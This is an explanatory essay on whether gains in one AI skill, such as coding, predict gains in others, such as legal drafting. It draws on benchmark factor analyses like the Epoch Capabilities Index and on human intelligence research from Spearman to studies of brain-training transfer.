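# Whether progress on one AI capability predicts progress on others

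## What it means for one AI capability to predict another

Companies that build AI systems measure them on many separate skills, such as programming, mathematics and legal work. Researchers and forecasters disagree about how much these skills improve together. Some see a large gain in one as a reason to expect gains in the rest. Others think developers must train and pay for each skill separately. The answer matters for forecasts of how quickly AI will improve and for smaller decisions, such as whether a law firm should switch to a new model because programmers like it.

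A law firm could have faced that decision in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 37.3%. The firm would have needed to judge whether Astra would also be better at drafting contracts.

The early reports on Astra's legal work can all be accurate even though they look inconsistent, because they assess different things. A research head at Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, called Astra a "significant quality improvement" on complex legal tasks. Legora, another legal software company, measured a gain of nearly 40% on one task, checking draft accounts against their supporting schedules, but only about 3% on average across its whole set of legal tasks, according to Artificial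 Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At the end of October, Astra ranked 24th of 33 models on a test of legal work in Vals AI's public ranking, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

### How a language model acquires its skills

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. The text comes from across the internet and includes both program code and court judgments, so the model gets some practice at most skills without anyone targeting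 them.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as contracts with a lawyer's corrections. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires no example answers. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and each attempt counts as its own score minus the group's average. If two attempts in eight succeed (score 1) and six fail (score 0), the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's weights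 accordingly.

This technique suits programming well because a computer can check a program thousands of times an hour at almost no cost. An indemnity clause has no comparable automatic check, so somebody has to write down what a good clause contains and arrange for a human or machine judge to apply the list. Coding might therefore advance faster than legal work for economic reasons, whatever the two have in common.

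A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Alexander (2026) argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that the choice of tasks determines what "good performance" means. Astra's scores show this even within programming. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark in the same announcement, Astra scored 74.1% against 72.7% for the older model, and a reader who saw only those scores would not think Astra "much better at programming". Scores can also make a system look better than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful a system is in practice.

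### Four relations between two skills

Let A be programming and B legal drafting. "A predicts B" can mean at least four things.

*Correlation* means that, across a population of systems, models that score high on capability A tend to score high on capability B. Epoch AI, a research institute, relies on this when it combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number would describe the models badly if their scores on different benchmarks were only weakly correlated. Correlation alone doesn't explain why the scores are related.

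*Transfer* means that training a system on A changes how well that system does B. Wu and colleagues trained small models on mathematics alone and found that their scores on a graduate-level science test rose by about 5 points, close to the gain from training on science itself. Transfer can be negative, and training on A can improve B even if training on B doesn't improve A. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), the experiment closest to the law firm's question, Hu, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on mathematics, code, or a mixture of other subjects. Training on code made the model worse on a group of tests that included legal, medical and financial ones. Training on the other subjects improved its mathematics. *LegalOne* (2026), an account of a family of legal models, similarly reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone improved the models' general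 reasoning, which surprised the developers. So training on law may improve mathematics even if training on code doesn't improve legal work. But Hu and colleagues used a model far smaller than Astra and tested it on set questions, which are very different from drafting a contract.

*Shared method* means that a learning procedure that worked for A also works for B when applied afresh to B. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by the same procedure in separate training runs. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes an example from law. The company took Kimi K3, a general model that anyone can download, and built about 1,750 practice tasks around invented client files. Another language model graded each task against a list of yes-or-no criteria, about fifty on average. After two months of reinforcement learning on roughly 150 chips, the new model completed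 almost twice as many reserved test tasks as Kimi K3 had. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. If they are right, a technique familiar from mathematics and code also works for law, but applying it there required new tasks, new grading lists and two more months of computing.

*Shared inputs* means that A and B improve together because both receive more computing power, money and staff. A university's physics and history departments may both get better after a large donation, though neither has taught the other anything. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese developer's model, describes training a separate expert model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then training a single model to imitate them all. A customer sees one product that has improved at everything, although the developer paid for several training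 runs.

Any of the four can hold without the others. Correlation without transfer is easy to find, even within programming. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) confirms that stronger models beat weaker ones on most coding tasks. But models that developers had trained towards one popular coding benchmark improved mostly on that benchmark, and some did worse than before on other coding tests.

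Skills can transfer within each AI system without being positively correlated across systems. Suppose that each unit of effort put into a skill raises that skill by 1 point and the other skill by 0.2. One company puts ten units into code and none into law, so its model scores 10 on code and 2 on law. A rival puts all ten into law, so its model scores 2 on code and 10 on law. Transfer is positive in both models, yet the model that is better at code is worse at law. If both companies then double their effort every year, both models improve at both skills because of shared inputs, but the correlation across models in any given year is still negative.

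The same training method can also work for two skills even if training on one does little to improve the other. Wu and colleagues used one procedure in five fields, and it worked in all of them, including instruction following, which barely improved with training on the other four. In the reverse case, a skill would improve when a model practises something related, even though nobody knows how to grade that skill and so cannot train it by reinforcement.

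### What each relation allows a forecaster to say

Untrained skills are the hard ones to forecast. Because pretraining affects nearly every skill, "untrained" here means that no developer has targeted the skill in later training.

Transfer directly supports a forecast that a neglected skill will improve. If training on code improves legal drafting, then legal drafting will get better even if nobody works on it. A shared method supports only a conditional forecast, that the skill will improve if somebody builds the tasks and grading for it. Shared inputs support a forecast only while money is being spent on the skill, and a neglected skill doesn't get that money.

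Forecasting one capability from its correlation with another assumes that the next system will be developed much as earlier ones were. That may well be true, but it needs its own argument. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability because both increase with age. The prediction works well for a child picked at random, but fails for a child wearing shoes two sizes too big. Similarly, a coding score may be a good guide to legal skill among models built in the usual way, but a poor one for a model whose developer put unusual effort into coding.

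Astra's results don't settle whether progress in code carries over to legal work. OpenAI says it gave the model "targeted training for professional environments", so any gains in legal work may have come partly from training aimed at office tasks. Outsiders can't separate those gains from any that carried over from code.

### Levels and rates

A law firm choosing software this month needs to know how good the model is at legal drafting now (its *level*), while someone planning how many junior lawyers to hire in 2029 needs to know how fast legal drafting is improving (the *rate*). The reports on Astra mix the two. Legora's 3% is a change from the previous model. The ranking by Vals AI is a level, with Astra completing 7.08% of the tasks and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, completing 27.08%. These results are compatible, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still rank near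 the bottom.

A relation that predicts one of these may be little help in predicting the other. Correlation across systems at a given date compares their levels, so a firm can use it to judge which of two models is probably better at legal work, but not whether either will be much better next year. Shared inputs can keep two skills improving at the same rate even if they started at very different levels. When transfer is weak, like the 0.2 in the example above, the forecast that law will improve when code does is correct but nearly useless, because a ten-point gain on code brings only a two-point gain on law.

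Comparing rates of improvement also requires a common unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. The legal test, for example, counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion, and Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks. As a simplified example, if a task had fifty criteria and a model met each one independently, the model would complete the task about 13% of the time at 96% per criterion (0.96^50) and about 60% of the time at 99%. The same improvement would be a gain of 3 points on one measure and 47 on the other. If law seems to be improving more slowly than code, the difference may therefore come from how the two tests are scored. This problem affects rankings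 of models on a single test less, which is one reason levels are easier to compare than rates.

### The two views

Positions on this range from the *shared-ability view* to the *separate-skills view*. In the shared-ability view, one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the separate-skills view, abilities are largely independent, and each needs its own data, training or design. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the researcher Greg Burnham calls a world that matches the first view "deep" and one that matches the second "contingent".

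If the shared-ability view is right, a better model should be better even at strange tasks no developer thought of, and general models should eventually outperform specialist systems. If the separate-skills view is right, improvement should not extend far beyond what developers chose to train, and they should have to keep buying expert data for each field.

Harvey's history offers some support for both views. Harvey announced in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) that its proprietary models clearly outperformed public ones on legal tasks. According to Sacra's investment research piece *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic later beat Harvey's custom model on the same benchmark, and Harvey dropped the custom model. That result fits the shared-ability view. Harvey then went back to training its own legal model and reported the near-doubling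 described above, which fits the separate-skills view. Neither episode is decisive. The makers of the general models may have bought legal training data in the meantime, and Harvey's newer model started from a strong general one, so its success could depend on the broad ability that the separate-skills view plays down.

A cleaner test would be to check whether the models that lead on other tasks also lead on a task so unusual that no model had been trained for it. Burnham suggests this but notes that outsiders cannot tell which tasks are unusual, because they do not know what the models were trained on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model on one skill and measuring another, though the models they train are mostly much smaller than the leading ones.

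The truth may lie between these extremes. Wu and colleagues found that mathematics, science and code reinforced one another in their small models, while instruction following and the use of software tools were largely separate. If larger models follow the same pattern, skills come in clusters, and a gain in one skill helps predict gains within its cluster but few outside it. The law firm would then need to know which cluster includes contract drafting. The results of Hu and colleagues are weak evidence that it is not in the same cluster as code.

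## General ability and separate skills in human intelligence research

Psychologists have debated the shared-ability and separate-skills views of human intelligence for more than a century. The debate goes back to a 1904 paper by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. He tested 123 people, most of them schoolchildren, and looked at whether those who did well at one thing also did well at others.

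He improvised his measures of intelligence. At a village school he used the teacher's ranking of the pupils by brightness and asked the oldest child to rank her companions by common sense outside school. At a preparatory school for boys he used examination results in Classics, French, English and mathematics. He also measured how small a difference in pitch each child could hear.

At the preparatory school, the average correlation between results in the four subjects was 0.71. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a correlation of 0 means that one ranking does not help predict the other.) Even the ability to tell two tones apart correlated with the school subjects at 0.57. Psychologists have since found that all pairs of tests correlate positively in almost every set of mental tests, a pattern they call the *positive manifold*.

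### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation was that every score has two parts. One part comes from a general ability, *g*, which all the tests draw on, and the other is specific to the test:

score = loading × g + specific part

The *loading* measures how strongly a test depends on g. Suppose that all scores, and g itself, have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other. The correlation between two tests is then the average, across people, of one score times the other. Multiplying out the formulas for the two scores gives four terms. Three contain a specific part and average to zero, and the fourth averages to the product of the two loadings, so the correlation equals that product.

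If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on g, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a puzzle test 0.6, vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.56 and with puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of variation in its scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles.

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is the loading of 0.8. Checking whether the model is wrong requires at least four tests, because almost any three positive correlations have loadings that fit them. If a memory test with a loading of 0.5 is added, it correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if the model is right, multiplying the two correlations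 gives the same answer each time. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are about 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is a fair match given that he had no more than 33 boys.

*Factor analysis* generalizes this calculation. It takes a whole table of correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce it. Researchers have recently applied it to the benchmark scores of language models. In people, the average correlation between tests in a varied set is usually about 0.45 to 0.50, and g accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

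With a correlation of 0.5 between two tests, a person's score on one can still differ a lot from their score on the other. People who score two standard deviations above the mean on one test average only one above the mean on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who are above the mean on one test are below it on the other.

Spearman went further and concluded that the ability common to school subjects and the ability common to the senses were the same. At the village school, his measures of intelligence correlated with his measures of hearing, sight and touch at only 0.38. He argued that measurement errors had lowered this figure, and he corrected for them using the correlations within each group of measures, which were 0.55 for intelligence and 0.25 for the senses. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives about 1.02, which he took to mean a perfect correlation.

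The correction assumes that the three sense tests correlated at only 0.25 because each was an imprecise measure of the same thing. If they partly measured different things, the correction is too large, and Spearman warned in the paper that it could then produce impossible values above 1. A second formula, which he used as a check, also gave a value close to 1. He got 1.00 again at the preparatory school, where he used pitch discrimination and musical talent as the two sensory abilities. But those two correlated at only 0.40, so the same doubt applies.

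He also found an exception, because similar exercises formed small clusters. Two Latin exercises had something in common beyond general ability, and so did two French exercises. If each pair shared only general ability, what the Latin pair shared should have correlated with what the French pair shared at 1, as he had expected, but the correlation was 0.86.

### Thurstone, Gardner and Carroll

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, made such clusters the centre of his theory. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938) he analysed university students' scores on 56 tests, looking for factors that each mattered a lot for some tests and hardly at all for others. He settled on seven, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory. His method favoured separate factors over a general one, which partly explains why he found no general factor. When he later tested schoolchildren,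 the primary abilities correlated with each other, and a factor analysis of those abilities produced a general factor.

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner went further and proposed a set of independent "intelligences", including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily ones. Most of his evidence came from sources other than mental tests, such as brain injuries that destroy one ability but spare others, and prodigies who excel at a single thing. In *Beyond g* (2006), Visser, Ashton and Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight such intelligences. The tests of language, logic and spatial ability shared a large general factor, while tests that relied on movement or the senses depended on it much less. Gardner therefore seems to have been wrong that the abilities schools and employers usually test are independent, but closer to right about physical skills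 such as dancing.

Most researchers came to describe mental abilities as a hierarchy. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). He put dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle and general ability, or g, at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement that a structure of this kind describes how test scores are related. Psychologists still disagree about what causes those relations.

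### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who argued with Spearman for decades, showed that the correlations between test scores can arise without g being an actual property of the brain, such as its speed or efficiency. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) describes Thomson's model and the dispute it caused.

Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called "bonds". He left open whether these were inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. In his model, each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those bonds.

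Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each varying equally from person to person, and two tests each use a random half of them. On average, the tests share 250 of their 500 elements. Because the elements are independent, only the shared ones make the scores rise and fall together. The correlation is therefore 250/500, or 0.5, which is about what psychologists find in real tests. More generally, if the tests use fractions p and q of the elements, their scores correlate at √(p × q).

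This mind has nothing like a single general ability. If ten tests each draw a random half of its elements, only about one element in 1,000 appears in all ten. Yet tests that draw 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, as in the example with one general ability. With four tests, the products of the correlations also match, which is the pattern Spearman took as the sign of g. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude in *Measuring Mental Capacity* that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, so more test scores of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

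Tredoux thinks that Thomson's model assumes general ability without saying so. Because any element can contribute to any test, he regards the pool of elements as general intelligence divided into small parts, and the fraction that a test draws on as the same thing as the test's loading on general intelligence. He also doubts that minds could work this way. A hard problem often has steps that depend on one another, and something has to put them in order, which more independent elements wouldn't do. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, thought the model too vague to refute.

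The objection about relabelling is correct about the correlations, but the models have different implications for what happens when a person improves. An increase in g would raise every score, while strengthening one of Thomson's elements would raise scores only on the tests that use it, and only slightly.

In a more recent account, called *mutualism*, skills correlate because they help one another grow (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006, *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*). For instance, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier and learns more words by reading. The paper's model uses equations that ecologists devised for interacting species, but a simpler example with two skills shows the idea. Suppose each skill settles at its own potential plus a quarter of the other skill's level. A child with potentials of 10 and 6 then ends up with skills of about 12.3 and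 9.1. If the two potentials are uncorrelated across children and vary equally, the resulting skills still correlate at 0.47.

Mutualism seems to imply that the general factor should strengthen during childhood, as the skills have more time to affect one another. Gignac (2013), in *Dynamic Mutualism versus g Factor Theory*, looked for this in test results from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many tests each age group took. He concluded that the data did not confirm the theory, but noted important limitations in his study.

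In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) develop Thomson's idea by specifying the processes that tests use. They argue that most tests need the same few executive processes, such as those that keep information in mind and control attention, and that each test also needs processes specific to its kind of content. A verbal test and a spatial test correlate because both need the executive processes, and two verbal tests correlate more strongly because they also share verbal processes. This explains both Thurstone's clusters and the general factor. When Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores on these assumptions, without including a general ability, a general-factor model still fitted the results.

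Their theory also explains why test scores tend to correlate more strongly among people of low ability. In a simplified version, a person solves a problem only if both the executive processes and the specific ones succeed. Someone whose executive processes succeed half the time can't get more than half the answers right on any test, however good their vocabulary. When the executive processes nearly always succeed, a person's scores depend mostly on the specific skills, which vary from one test to the next.

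Defenders of g point to how stable and useful it is. According to an article in The Psychologist, about half of the variation in intelligence test scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, and the scores help predict how people's lives turn out. Tredoux complains that Thomson never dealt with this predictive power. The predictive power is good evidence that the scores measure something real and lasting, but weaker evidence for a single ability, because a sum of many lasting elements would also predict success at jobs that use them.

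### Does practice on one skill improve another?

Improving one skill and then measuring others is a more direct test of whether progress spreads. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth did this before Spearman's paper appeared, when schools justified teaching Latin partly as exercise for the mind in general. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), they checked whether even very similar skills improved together.

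In one experiment, five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every letter A on a sheet of capitals. They improved at the practised task, but much of the gain did not carry over to the other tasks. Among those, accuracy rose most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, pairs that each included one of the practised letters.

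In Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, one subject spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and his time for a set of pages fell from 617 to 431 seconds while his errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, his time hardly changed and his errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share *identical elements*, such as the same letter or the same habit of moving the eyes.

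Both men admitted that these experiments were rough. They had few subjects, and the pages used before and after practice were not equally hard. But the men did test eight other people twice with no practice in between, and those people also got faster, by 5 to 14% depending on the test. Without this group, that much of the trained subjects' improvement would have been mistaken for an effect of training.

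Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that a correlation between two skills does not prove that improving one improves the other, because people might be born with similar capacities for both. They thought the absence of a correlation did prove that improving one does not improve the other. This second inference is less safe, because people who practise one skill a great deal may have little time left for the other, which can hide a real benefit from the first skill to the second.

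In 2010, Owen, Hampshire and colleagues reported a much larger trial in *Putting Brain Training to the Test*. It involved 11,430 people who trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised memory, attention and arithmetic, and a comparison group looked up answers to obscure questions. Both training groups improved at the tasks they practised, but on separate tests of reasoning and memory they gained very little, about as much as the comparison group. In the group that practised memory, the average number of digits people could remember rose by about 0.03.

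*A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) compared people who used brain-training programs with people who did not, in two surveys with 60,222 participants. The users had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. This is weak evidence on its own, since people who worry about their memory may be more likely to buy the programs, but the result is consistent with the earlier trial.

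Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the studies in which children took chess or music lessons and then sat tests of thinking or school subjects. They found small to moderate benefits, which shrank as the quality of the studies rose. Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than other people, but for chess the likely explanation is that intelligent people are more inclined to take it up and stick with it.

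In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) combine 14 analyses of this kind, with 21,968 participants, on memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. They distinguish *near transfer*, to tasks closely related to the training, from *far transfer*, to tasks only loosely related to it, as when studying algebra helps someone learn Chinese. They found that near transfer did occur, while far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before corrections, which would be less than two points on an IQ scale.

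Even that small effect disappeared when Gobet and Sala counted only the better studies and allowed for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. In those studies the comparison group also did some activity, so both groups had reason to expect an improvement. The average effect was 0.00, and the separate averages for each kind of training and age group all fell between −0.03 and 0.02.

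Many researchers in the field are more hopeful. In 2019, 48 of them published a joint article on how to study cognitive training, which Gobet and Sala criticise. Some also object that programs differ too much for a single average to be meaningful. Gobet and Sala reply that the averages for the different programs vary no more than chance would produce. Their reply is persuasive for memory exercises, where they had dozens of well-controlled samples, but much less so for chess, where they had three.

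Other reviews report mixed results. Of the 16 meta-analyses covered in *Training Willpower*, ten reported near transfer and four reported far transfer. But the review counts an improvement in resisting automatic responses after memory training as far transfer, and that skill is much closer to the training than school results are. In older adults with mild cognitive impairment, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* puts the average far-transfer effect at 0.23, based on eight trials with 586 people. One trial reported a far larger effect than the rest. The margin of error for the average runs from −0.35 to 0.81, so a useful benefit for this group remains possible.

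The training programs in these studies were mostly short, and years of schooling might improve distant abilities even if six weeks of exercises cannot. Within that limit, the human evidence supports both a correlation of around 0.5 between abilities across people and the finding that training one ability does almost nothing for distant ones. These two results are compatible.

All the explanations of the general factor can accommodate this. In Spearman's model, practice could raise the part of a score that is specific to the test without changing g. In Thomson's, it could strengthen a few elements that hardly any other test uses. The result is hardest to explain under mutualism, in which skills improve one another, but these effects might be too slow to appear within weeks.

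Practice of this kind also makes a score a worse guide to other abilities. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5, and a woman scores one standard deviation above average on the first. Her expected score on the second is half a standard deviation above average. She then practises the first test until she scores two standard deviations above average. Someone who knew only her new score would predict one standard deviation above average on the second test, but if the practice did not transfer, the best prediction is still half a standard deviation.

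## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

AI models also show a positive manifold, and most studies find stronger correlations between benchmarks than psychologists find between mental tests. Several research groups have treated models like people taking a set of tests and looked for a general factor in their scores. Their results differ widely. One analysis found that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation, while another found eight separate skills.

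### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. Averaging each model's results wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once every new model scores close to 100%.

The method gives each model a *capability* and each benchmark a *difficulty* on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a *slope*. The expected score is then

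expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, relates a model's capability to its expected score on a benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a much weaker model close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope determines how fast the score climbs in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes about 13 points.

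A computer chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on two benchmarks link them. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, Model B scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, and Model C scores 50% on the hard one. On the curve, B's scores put it 10 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 10 points below that of the hard one. C is therefore 20 points more capable than A, although they have no benchmark in common.

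The formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty score would not change its predictions. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point on the index means only a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a single number can describe a model. They say this is false, but they adopted the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

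The predictions were fairly accurate, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues' single capability number also predicted a measure outside the data, the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that it completes half the time. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale, while individual benchmarks with enough data to check accounted for a median of 62%.

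The prediction errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on it. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two developers had different priorities. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch also publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

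### How strongly benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured agreement between benchmarks using rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a maths test and a coding test. So a coding benchmark is almost as good a guide as another maths benchmark to which of two models is better at maths. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and the correlations are higher because many of the models came out years apart.

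Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied *principal component analysis* to the same kind of data. This technique finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. These sums are called components. Unlike factor analysis, the technique does not separate out the part of each score that is specific to one test. If all benchmarks were copies of each other, the largest component would capture all the variation.

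In Burnham's data, the general factor explained about half of the variance in benchmark scores, close to the share that g explains in human test scores. All the benchmarks had positive weights of similar size. Among the twelve that mattered most, the weights ranged from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems to 0.30 for a graduate-level science test.

The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software or works through a long job, such as office work in a simulated company or the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on video questions, a visual physics test and very hard mathematics. Burnham first interpreted it as being good at long tasks and bad at vision, and perhaps at maths. Then a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and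 the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

Claudiness describes a model's strengths relative to its own general level. A model with high Claudiness may still be good at mathematics, but less good than its other results suggest. The exact sizes of the components are somewhat uncertain because many scores were missing. Burnham filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may make the data look simpler than they are.

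### From one factor to eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first attempts to find factors in models' scores. Using models from around the time of GPT-3, the researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so a general factor could underlie all three, as it did with Thurstone's primary abilities. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as the researchers had expected with so few language models.

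David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the psychologist who had tested mutualism in people, then analysed hundreds of models from a public leaderboard. They tried to sort the tests into categories psychologists use for people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that these categories did not fit. The scores instead fit a general factor on which every test depended, together with a narrower factor for reading, writing and knowledge.

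More recent studies have had mixed results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks and needed only one factor. Each benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor, so it accounts for at least 58% of the variation on every one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger general component in five well-known tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding.

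Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors, including everyday language understanding, reading long documents and graduate-level reasoning. Tests that look alike, such as the factual question sets GPQA and TriviaQA, sometimes depended mainly on different factors. The researchers suggest that GPQA requires a model to work through physics problems, while TriviaQA mostly requires it to find evidence.

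| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac, as described by Kearns | 591 | 12 | A general factor with about 66%, and a narrower one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90% |

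### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the percentage depends on the number of tests. If every pair among *k* tests correlates at *r*, the largest principal component captures (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and about 53% for twenty. A high percentage from a few tests is therefore less impressive than it looks. The small number of tests can't explain away Krakauer's result, though, because 90% on five tests still requires an average correlation of nearly 0.9.

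The choice of method matters more. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. This assumption tends to spread what all the tests share over several factors, as it did in Thurstone's early work. They chose how many factors to keep partly by a rule that retains any factor capturing more variation than a single test does, which is a fairly low bar. Burnham instead compared the data with random numbers, as did Haznitrama and colleagues.

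Some of the eight factors are also weak. The factor for social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38, so it accounts for at most about 14% of the variation on any test. But all eight reappeared when Maimon and colleagues left out a random 30% of the models, and results on 12 tests were enough to reconstruct a new model's scores on the rest. The eight factors may well be a useful description of models' strengths and weaknesses, even if most of the variation is general.

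The answer also depends on the assumed relation between ability and score. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks. Assuming a straight-line relation, he found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. With an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, he instead found two factors of similar size (41% and 37%) and a smaller one (14%). Kearns argues that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. But his figures hardly changed when he added model size to the S-shaped version, so the curve seems to explain most of the difference between the two results.

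The ADeLe Team, which is developing a different way to evaluate AI, argues that the factors found depend on which models and tests are used. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If no model can count the chairs in a photograph, all scores on a counting test will be near zero, and no counting factor will appear. The same will happen if every model later learns to count, because all the scores will be near 100%. People's abilities change slowly enough for psychologists to ignore this problem, but each generation of AI models has different abilities from the last.

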